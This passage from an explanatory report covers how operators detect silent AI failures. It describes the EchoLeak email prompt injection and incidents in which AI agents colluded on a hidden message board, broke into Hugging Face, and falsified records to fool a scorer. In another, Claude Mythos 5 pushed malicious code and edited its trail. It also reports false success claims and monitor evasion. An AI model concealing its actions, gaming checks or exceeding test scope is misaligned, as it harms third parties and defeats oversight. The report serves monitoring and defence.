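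The behaviour is easier to believe than the totals. Glow gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5, a similar task on a test version of Minesweeper, and the agent created a public repository for its screenshots. That was a single test, but anyone with a coding agent can repeat it.

### Instructions hidden in an email

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the AI, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could read the email along with confidential files, follow the attacker's instructions and send some of the files' contents outside the company. The employee would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

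Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published, and said that no customers had been affected. People often treat a statement like this as proof that nobody used a flaw, but how much it proves depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an attacker used the flaw, and *d* the chance that a search would find the attack if there was one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that an attacker used it is

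*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent if the search would find nine attacks in ten, but only to 9 per cent if it would find one in ten. Microsoft runs the service and could search records that its customers can't see, so its statement is more convincing than a customer's would be. But *d* still depends on how long Microsoft kept those records and whether an attack would look different from ordinary use.

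There is less evidence about the screenshots. Glow has not said whether anyone else downloaded them, so there is no search result to assess.

### Traffic records, decoys and public searches

A company can keep a record of its outgoing traffic that shows which program sent data, where and how much. cereblab used such a record to catch Grok Build sending data. In a test with a 12 GB project, it had sent more than 5 GB by the time the recording stopped. ferstar used the same kind of record to establish that the large ZCode archive had not been sent.

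A coding tool has to send some code to its vendor, so the company needs to know what is normal. According to 虎嗅网, Cursor, a rival tool, uploads every file when it first indexes a project and afterwards sends only the changes. A large upload on the first day may be normal, but one before every prompt is not. An alarm set at 100 MB a day would have caught Grok Build, but not a 15 KB snapshot. Traffic records also can't show what is in an archive if the tool encrypted it before sending.

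The smallest leaks can fit inside ordinary messages, where an alarm based on the amount of traffic would not detect them. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude Code checked users' time zones and network settings, then passed its conclusions to Anthropic through hidden characters in the text it sent to the model. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was a deliberate experiment to detect account abuse and people using Claude's answers to train rival models.

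A *decoy* is a fake file or password that no honest person has a reason to use. If someone tries to log in with a decoy password, the company knows that someone has a copy they shouldn't have. If each project or folder has a different decoy, the one used shows where the copy came from. If five of the 100 passwords in a stolen project are decoys and the thief tries ten at random, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one is a decoy. But decoys detect only use, so they will never set off an alarm if a vendor stores a project and nobody opens it.

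A company can also search public sites for its own material. To find the screenshots, it would start with the personal accounts of everyone who works or has worked on its private code.

| Leak | Would traffic records reveal it? | Would a decoy password reveal it? | Would a public search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | Yes for a large project, but probably not for a 15 KB snapshot | Only if someone decrypted the archive and tried the password | No, the storage was private |
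| Grok Build | Yes, and they did | Only if someone tried the password | No, unless someone published the files |
| Screenshots | Probably not, because developers send work to GitHub all day | Only if the password was visible in a picture | Yes, if it covered personal accounts |
| EchoLeak | Probably not, because the data could leave in small amounts through a trusted Microsoft address | Yes, if the attacker took the password and tried it | No, unless the attacker published the data |

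The four leaks would have needed different checks, so a company that relies on only one check will miss some of them. Traffic records are the best place to start looking for a vendor's uploads because they show uploads even if nobody misuses the data.

### What late discovery can still repair

Changing a password makes every copy of it useless, including copies that nobody has found. The company should change exposed passwords before hunting for copies. If a Git history leaked, the exposed passwords include any that programmers deleted from the code years ago but never changed. Glow also advises companies to remove published images everywhere they appear and to ask anyone with a copy to delete it, but nobody can check that everyone has complied.

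No such change is possible for a customer's billing records or a company's source code. Once a stranger has read them, the company can only keep others from reading them and tell the people affected. The law may require it to tell them once somebody has recognised the leak. Some secrets do expire, such as a screenshot of an unreleased feature, which is of little use to a rival after the launch.

The harm from detecting a leak late depends on what leaked. If a password leaks on 1 July and the company changes it on 9 September, a thief has 70 days to use it, and finding the leak a month sooner would remove a month of that risk. If a billing record leaks, the first download may do all the harm, and finding the leak a week later would then be too late to help that customer.

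Some precautions work even if nobody discovers the leak. A thief can use a stolen password for at most a day if it expires after a day. If the manufacturer's developers had tested their billing screen with invented customers, the agent would still have published the screenshots, but the images would not have contained the utility company's records.

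## Choose checks that search for silent failures

Short-lived passwords and invented test data limit the damage from leaks that nobody finds. Most other silent failures continue until somebody looks for them, and a badly chosen check can be worse than none because it falsely reassures people.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its readings stay normal while the system is failing and nothing else the operator measures reveals the failure. The blindness is *incidental* if the operator could take a measurement that would reveal the failure but doesn't, and the remedy is to add that measurement. The blindness is *structural* if no available measurement would reveal the failure, so someone has to bring in a reference from outside. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used program for training language models. A one-line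 mistake corrupted the calculations that adjust the model, while the figures that engineers watch during training looked normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with another developer's specification.

Bajaj also collected incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and company postmortems, and classed 53 per cent of the 36 verifiable ones as silent. All 36 eventually came to light, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of all failures that are silent. A finding by Pandey, which Bajaj cites, is more useful for choosing checks. Of the seven ways Pandey studied in which AI agents fail in production, no standard metric detected more than two. An operator would need at least four metrics to cover all seven, even if no two metrics detected the same kind of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of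 the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj discloses that Pandey also served as the independent annotator for the incident labels, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) suggests finding blind checks by asking what a check would show if the thing it verifies had already failed. Wu asked this about the personal assistant behind the 22 silent incidents described earlier. A program meant to verify an audit log reported success even when somebody had deleted the whole log. A weekly health check had passed for three months because it was testing the last backup model instead of the main one.

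### Compare a random sample with a reference

In a random audit, reviewers compare randomly chosen outputs with a reference, such as a recording or the original document. This works well for finding fairly common faults in outputs that look normal. It can reveal faults that nobody had thought of, and it gives an estimate of how common they are.

An audit of about 300 random cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1 per cent of outputs, by the rule of three. For the same chance of including a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 outputs, the audit needs about 30,000 cases.

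*Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI tools that write medical notes, suggests that doctors pick about 1 in 20 of their visits and, for each, write or dictate a short note of their own before reading the AI's. If they read the AI's first, its fluent draft can easily shape what they remember. In a clinic where 15 doctors each see 20 patients a day for 20 days a month, 1 in 20 visits comes to 300 a month, just enough to find a fault that affects 1 per cent of visits. At five minutes a note, the audit takes 25 hours a month, or 100 minutes per doctor. If the clinic keeps recordings, they are a better reference than the doctor's memory.

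The same clinic would need more than eight years to audit 30,000 notes. A hundred such clinics could do it in a month, but only if somebody combined their results. Each clinic would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault that month, and a clinic that did see it would probably treat it as a one-off. A software vendor or regulator is better placed to audit for rare faults because it can pool results from many clinics.

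*Beyond Time Saved* also recommends routinely checking visits that involve a lot of information or emotion, such as first consultations and serious diagnoses. This can save a lot of work. If a fault affects 1 note in 1,000, and 60 per cent of the cases fall in the most complex tenth of visits, it affects 6 in 1,000 notes from those visits. The clinic would then need to check about 500 notes from that tenth, rather than 3,000 from all visits. But it would still need to check some random notes to estimate the overall rate and to find faults that occur only in simple visits.

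The detection lag also depends on how often the audit takes place. Suppose a fault begins at a random time between checks that are *T* days apart, and each check finds it with probability *c*. The next check comes *T*/2 days later on average. Finding the fault takes 1/*c* checks on average, so there are 1/*c* − 1 further intervals. The average lag is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*c* − 1) = *T*(1/*c* − 1/2)

| Days between checks | Chance that each check finds the fault | Average days undetected |
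|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 18 |
| 30 | 50% | 45 |
| 30 | 10% | 285 |
| 7 | 50% | 10.5 |
| 7 | 10% | 66.5 |

Auditors find faults sooner if they spread the same amount of reading over the month. If a fault affects 1 per cent of notes, an auditor who reads 300 notes once a month will find it after about 16 days on average, while one who reads ten notes a day will find it after about ten days.

The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the auditor has no recording and the doctor has forgotten the symptom, next month's audit will miss the same kind of omission for the same reason. The auditor then needs a better reference to check against, because repeating the check more often won't help.

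### Plant cases with known answers

A tester can also give the system a case with a known answer. For example, an actor playing a patient could mention chest tightness on the way out of the room, and the tester could check whether the summary includes it. This method suits rare but dangerous situations that somebody can describe in advance. It needs no real patient's data, and 50 planted cases can cover a situation that a random audit might never include. Writing realistic cases takes most of the effort.

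Planted errors can also measure how well people review the AI's work. Suppose the clinic removes one symptom from each of 50 draft notes and the doctors catch 30 of the omissions. Their catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If they caught 120 real omissions in the same period, there were probably about 200 in all, of which they missed about 80. Before anyone relies on the notes, the clinic must restore the removed symptoms that the doctors didn't notice.

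An estimate based on planted errors is too optimistic if those errors are easier to spot than real ones. This is likely because people tend to plant errors they can imagine noticing. Planted cases also give misleading results if a system behaves differently when watched.

Wu tests the checks themselves by sabotaging them. For each past failure that a detector is supposed to catch, Wu's test program switches the detector off and confirms that the failure now gets through. If switching it off makes no difference, the detector was doing nothing. Wu had once discovered that 67 audit checks had been running empty commands for months.

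Wu's records include two examples of how planted cases go wrong. In one, an alarm was supposed to sound when the assistant could not reach any language model. It searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but it passed its test because the test supplied the phrase. In the other, automated tests added invented failures to the assistant's real performance history about three times a day for roughly two months. Anyone who plants cases in a live system needs a reliable way to label and remove them.

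### Monitor every output and expect false alarms

An automated monitor checks every output and flags those that look wrong. It suits failures that are too rare for a random audit but easy enough to recognise. The main drawback is usually the time people spend on false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless ones, it raises 9,990 false alarms. About 8 per cent of the 10,890 alarms are real, and reviewing them all at two minutes each takes 363 hours.

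| Harmful conversations | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Reducing false positives usually helps reviewers more than raising sensitivity. In the 1-in-1,000 case, raising sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent would find 90 more harmful conversations, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would remove 8,991 false alarms. A second monitor with the original rates, applied only to the flagged conversations, would leave 810 true alarms and 100 false ones. That assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same language model.

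An operator who only wants to know whether a type of failure exists can read a random sample of the alarms. When 8 per cent of alarms are real, a sample of about 35 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful conversation. Without the monitor, the operator would need to sample about 3,000 conversations for the same chance. Finding and helping each affected user still requires reading every alarm.

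Checks vary widely in how much computing they need. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate models that screen a chatbot's messages. Their small classifier, which reads the chatbot's internal activations, takes under a millisecond. But they tested it on harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a plausible summary with a symptom missing.

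### An automated observer with ten silent failures of its own

A person reading the output had found most of the assistant's silent failures, so Wu tried to automate some of that reading with a program that checks the output every morning. The program uses five fixed rules to look for signs of past failures, such as error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the text.

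By then Wu had 24 labelled incidents. No program that only reads output could have detected 16 of them, for example because a job had died without producing any. Such a program could have detected three fully and five partly. The fixed rules caught all six test cases taken from past failures and raised no false alarms on four healthy texts, but they missed all four test cases of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. No rule covered these cases, and their wording was no different from that of true reports.

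Before looking at the trial data, Wu set the conditions for putting the observer into service, because people who build a detector want it to succeed. On its first run, the observer wrongly flagged the repeated star ratings in about ten sources. Wu fixed the error, and the observer then raised no alarms for 26 days. In the next stage, where an alarm would lower the assistant's quality score and alert a person, it raised none in 12 days. Wu's rules prohibited reporting this as perfect precision, because precision is the share of alarms that are real and there were no alarms.

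Twelve days without an alarm could be due to chance. The observer could have at least partly detected eight of the 24 incidents, and at the spring's rate of failure, about one 12-day period in five would contain none of that kind. By 5 October there had been 56 more daily records without an alarm, too many to explain by chance. Wu's repairs may have made these failures rarer, but the observer also missed some. On 18 August Wu noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility rating for its sources and overrated a social media post. That same day, Wu added a sixth rule to catch such errors.

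The observer itself had ten silent failures by the end of the study. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs while its log recorded success. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and flagged the report as cut off. On its first day in service, its reports stated that its verdicts affected the quality scores, but the scores didn't change. People found nearly all of these failures by auditing the code, investigating the records or doubting what the observer reported. Wu found an eleventh after the study ended.

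The result comes from one small system, and the AI model Claude helped build the observer and draft the paper. Still, the result is believable, partly because it is unflattering. Wu reasonably concludes that the observer can take over the search for known failures, leaving the weekly half-hour of human reading for new ones.

### Ask how well a monitor would do without reading anything

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested monitors on AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. The final state of the customer database determined whether each run succeeded. In most failures, the agent gave up and ended with a polite message.

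The main test used 596 failed runs and 64 successful ones. A monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the monitor uses | Score |
|---|---|
| How far the agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs | 0.79 |
| The number of steps | 0.72 |
| The length of the transcript | 0.64 |
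| How far the text is from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgement of the transcript | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked better than having a language model, Mistral-24B, read the transcript. The model labelled 99 per cent of the runs as failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. A stronger model might do better, but a successful run and a failed one can end with the same polite message, and the transcript may not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

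Reading the agent's activations was the best method, but only someone who runs the model can do that, and its score fell to 0.62 on failures where no tool returned an error. If the monitor flags a tenth of successful runs, a quarter of its alarms are real when 5 per cent of runs fail, but only 6 per cent are real when 1 per cent of runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

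They also tested monitors that identify the step where a run went wrong. On three of the test sets, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, and no method they tried did better. The rule did well because when an agent gives up without doing anything irreversible, benchmarks label the point where it gave up, which is usually at the end. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

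A buyer should ask how a monitor compares with a rule that ignores the outputs, because if 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate. The buyer should also ask whose conversations the vendor used to test the monitor. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customers, the score for comparing texts fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

### Reading a model's reasoning misses ordinary influences

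Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a hidden motive. Such monitoring works fairly well when someone has told the model to hide something. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested whether it also works when an irrelevant detail affects the answer and nobody has asked the model to conceal that effect.

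Researchers gave seven models from 2025 four kinds of task and looked for cases in which an added detail changed the answer. In one task, a user choosing a flight mentioned that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In some versions this was a passing remark, and in others the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor using GPT-5 then read the models' reasoning. It had a considerable advantage over a real monitor because the researchers told it exactly which detail to look for.

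The table gives the share of changed answers, or of significant shifts in ratings, for which the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Passing detail | Passing detail, with an instruction to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
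| Exam questions after examples with a pattern in the answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the other | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The right-hand column should worry developers most. In the everyday choices, the researchers added an instruction to base the analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. A developer might well use such an instruction to reduce bias, but the models still switched their choices almost as often as before and mentioned the reason much less.

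Detection improved when a model had to work through several linked facts to see that the detail applied. On everyday choices that allowed this, the share of changes detected rose from 12 to 51 per cent, so about half still went undetected. For the Claude models, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, because that is all Anthropic provides to customers. A monitor with the full text might do better.

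Duzan and Cooper Stickland knew that the detail had changed the answers because they also ran each task without it. The same comparison can test any suspected influence, even one the model doesn't mention, by swapping the detail and asking again. Reading the model's reasoning is more useful for discovering influences that nobody has thought to test, but finding none there is only weak evidence that none exist.

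### Compare with people who are not using the system

A staged release with a randomly chosen comparison group suits harms that appear in outcomes such as deaths, debts or repeat visits, and it works even if each output looks reasonable on its own. Some people have to wait for the tool, and everyone has to be followed up. The method can miss small changes, and it fails if people in the comparison group use the tool anyway.

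For tools that make predictions, hospitals can use a cheaper and less risky check, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls *silent deployment*. The hospital runs the tool on real patients and records its predictions, but nobody uses them to make decisions. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened.

Suppose a sepsis tool misses two thirds of cases, as Epic's did, but its maker claims it misses one in five. If 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients will include about 20 cases. The hospital would expect four misses and see about 13. If the maker's claim were true, the chance of seeing 13 or more would be about one in 66,000. A medium-sized hospital could therefore discover the problem within weeks, before any doctor relied on the tool.

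Silent deployment also prevents alerts from changing the outcomes they predict. Once the tool is in use, if an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop the predicted severe illness, so a correct alert can look like a false one. But a silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the tool. They might ignore accurate alerts, or watch patients less closely when no alert appears.

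### Give outside researchers access

Outside researchers have different incentives from the vendor and may think of checks that its staff would not. Which checks they can run depends on their access. With an ordinary account, they can plant cases and swap details. With logs, they can audit real outputs. If they can also link the logs to outcomes, they can look for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in a hospital's risk scores. With access to the model's activations, they can test monitors like Naagarajan and Streif's.

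Several teams are better than one if they work differently. If each of ten teams has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 65 per cent. If all ten run the same benchmark, that chance may be little better than 10 per cent.

Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit access, since logs contain private data and a model's design is commercially valuable. They can also use those reasons to avoid embarrassment, or give researchers only the data that makes the product look good. Clinical Leader (2026), a clinical-trial trade publication, recommends that research organisations secure a contractual right to audit AI tools or have somebody else evaluate them. A hospital has much more power to demand this before it signs the contract than after something goes wrong.

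Outside research is also slow and irregular. Researchers choose questions they can publish on, and by the time a paper appears the vendor may have replaced the model. Outside research is useful for finding faults that the operator has overlooked or has a reason to ignore, but it is a poor substitute for regular checks.

### Who runs the checks and pays for them

| Check | Who can run it | Main cost | Private data that people read |
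|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Whoever holds both the outputs and a reference | Reviewers' time | The sampled cases |
| Planted cases | Anyone who can use the system | Writing realistic cases | None |
| Automated monitoring | The operator or vendor | Reviewing false alarms | Every flagged output they open |
| Comparison group | Whoever controls the release and can learn the outcomes | Delay and follow-up | Outcomes, but not usually conversations |
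| Outside access | Independent researchers, who need permission to see logs | Preparing and protecting the data | Anything from none to full records |

Often nobody is clearly responsible for checking for silent failures. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in medical AI, where hospitals and vendors may not have settled who monitors a system and who corrects it. In practice, much of the work falls to the doctor using the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The article calls the assumption behind this fragile, because clinicians are already short of time and attention. The legal scholar Nicholson Price similarly argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians (reported in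 *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

A doctor's review is useful, but it can't replace the other checks. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* counts doctors' edits and overrides as evidence about a tool, and these are very easy to collect. But if doctors edit fewer notes each month, either the notes are getting better or the doctors have stopped reading them carefully. Planting a few errors in the notes would help a clinic tell which.

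Practice lags well behind these recommendations. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the tool afterwards. The title goes further than this evidence, since a hospital may have an arrangement that the study didn't mention. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to 22 per cent of deployments having such an arrangement.

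Other reviews suggest a similar gap. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measurements and statistical methods to use. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Some of the devices may do jobs too minor to need such a study, but it is very unlikely that nearly all of them do.

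A vendor can check most cheaply because it has the logs and can pool results from all its customers, but it loses money and reputation when it finds a fault. The vendor could pay for the checks while a regulator or a group of customers picks the sample and publishes the results. In the clinic's case, the vendor could pay for the 25 hours of auditing a month, and an independent body could combine the findings from all the clinics.

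### Search without reading more than necessary

Checks can invade the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. If staff reviewed every alarm in the million-conversation example, they would read 9,990 harmless private conversations to find 900 harmful ones. A monitor with fewer false alarms would protect privacy as well as save time. Operators can also have software remove names before staff read the conversations, limit who sees the alarms, and read only a random sample when they don't need to identify each victim.

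A clinic that deletes its recordings to protect patients loses the reference it needs for its audit. If it keeps a random 5 per cent for a month, it can do the whole audit described above and still delete the rest immediately. Naagarajan and Streif tested only on public benchmarks, and note that monitoring real logs would require measures such as letting users see and delete their data. An operator could delete a user's data on request and still keep a record that it had audited the case and whether it had found a fault.

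Asking for consent is fairer, but it can bias the audit. Suppose a fifth of patients refuse to let anyone keep a recording, many of them because they want to discuss addiction or mental illness. If the software leaves out those subjects more often than others, the audit will underestimate how often it omits things, and a larger sample of consenting patients won't correct the bias. The clinic could instead have actors pose as patients and raise the same subjects, without keeping a recording of anyone who refused.

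## Allow for systems that conceal what they did

Most checks compare an AI system's output with a record of what happened, such as a log or a recording. They work on honest errors because these errors don't change the record. An agent that can write to its own log may be able to change it, and a false report may then pass the check because it matches a false record.

### Mistakes, false claims and concealment

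Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 10,000 customer records to a new database. Forty of them fail to copy, but the agent reports that it copied them all. There are three ways this could happen:

- *The agent is mistaken.* The copying program wrongly signalled success, so the log contains no sign of a problem and the agent's report agrees with it.
- *The agent claims a success it did not have.* The log contains 40 error messages, and the report leaves them out.
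- *The agent acts to avoid discovery.* It deletes the error messages, then removes the 40 customers from the old database so that the totals match.

Reading the log would expose the false claim but not the mistake, while counting the records in both databases would expose either. Neither check would expose the concealment. The company would discover it only if someone had a backup that the agent couldn't alter, or if one of the 40 customers complained. These cases differ in what the agent did and what the log contained. It is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, and a company can usually choose its checks without knowing that.

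### How often models claim success falsely

OpenAI measured false claims before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It gave models impossible coding tasks and counted how often they misled the user about the result. Its older model o3 did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, and o3 still answered confidently in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

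These rates are high partly because the models had no way to succeed. In a sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's. The monitor read the models' reasoning, so it would have missed any deception that the reasoning did not reveal. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence that training can reduce false claims than of how often current models make them.

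Training can also make undetected false successes more common, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found the case when it reviewed its training records after the Hugging Face break-in. Attempts at this kind of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

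### Why detection rates for honest errors no longer apply

Suppose an operator's check catches 90 per cent of planted errors. The system has 1,000 real failures, of which 900 are honest errors and 100 are concealed. If the check catches 90 per cent of the honest errors and 10 per cent of the concealed ones, it finds 820 failures. The operator divides 820 by 0.9, estimates a total of about 911 failures, and concludes that the check missed 91. It actually missed 180, and half of those were concealed. Planting more errors of the same kind won't correct the estimate, because the planted errors aren't concealed.

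A second check may add nothing if it reads the same falsified log as the first. The operator would gain more from one record that the agent can't change.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, not working for customers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents that got stuck looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. They also left messages for each other on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

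OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the agents' transcripts. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

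The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, the outside investigation and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
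| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then security staff | Suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring, after an outage | Agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the board | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face, using AI-assisted monitoring | A break-in that had begun on 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
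| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the harm within about two days, but attributing it took another week. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, the companies found that the same stolen credentials had turned up in both investigations. That was nine days after the break-in began and 69 days after an agent left the first note for others, on 12 May.

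Concealment explains little of this delay. OpenAI staff had seen the message board at least twice before the attack, so the process for getting faults fixed failed after people had noticed something. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that the agents tried to falsify their own records in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). The falsified passages they found were small, obvious tests. Whenever the agents stated a purpose in their reasoning, it was to fool the scorer, not people. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's version didn't.

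The 7 per cent comes only from agents that used the message board, and it is not a rate of false success. It is also probably too low, because the AI classifier that searched the transcripts missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified its record, and they could not rule out more sophisticated cases.

The investigators had a large advantage because the agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning. Many used it to discuss openly how they might tamper with the rest of the record. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. Future investigators can't count on the same advantage.

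An agent may also be able to access the monitoring systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

### Who noticed Claude Mythos 5's attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month, also during a test rather than in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

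In the most serious run in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute has found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. It therefore took about three days at most to stop the activity, and nearly all of that time passed before the alert.

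The alarm was partly luck, because it came from general security monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test, and because the agent's route around a restriction happened to be conspicuous. The maintainer had already seen enough to reject the code, but presumably couldn't have known that it came from a British government test. Hugging Face, too, could recognise the danger but not trace it.

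The institute later investigated whether the model had understood what it was doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

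This makes monitoring harder even if the agent doesn't alter the log. A reviewer who reads that the targets are simulated may accept the explanation and let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence about a model, even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

### Is deception an engineering problem?

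In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case for resilience relies partly on noticing harm, consider deception an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They reject the idea that a sufficiently capable system would inevitably defeat every attempt to detect its deception. They argue that defenders can inspect the system's internals, that advances in AI improve detection as well as deception, and that many defences are downstream of the AI system.

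OpenAI's follow-up tests support the engineering view. The instructions and surrounding software that it already uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in this test. Its production review system would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But engineers can only correct the deception they find. If training penalises a model when a monitor catches it deceiving and rewards it when the monitor doesn't, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop deceiving.

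OpenAI and the outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which helped them, but the outside investigators could not run their own experiments on the main model. Being able to inspect the system didn't help Hugging Face, which didn't know which model had attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of inspection depends on how developers design their systems and how much they invest in understanding them. In the UK test, anyone reading the reasoning would also have had to recognise that Mythos 5's explanations were invalid.

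The evidence that AI improves detection is stronger. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by using language models to pick out real warnings from routine security data. Its AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues also depended on AI agents to read their transcripts, which cost about $400,000 in usage credits, and they describe the agents as often unreliable.

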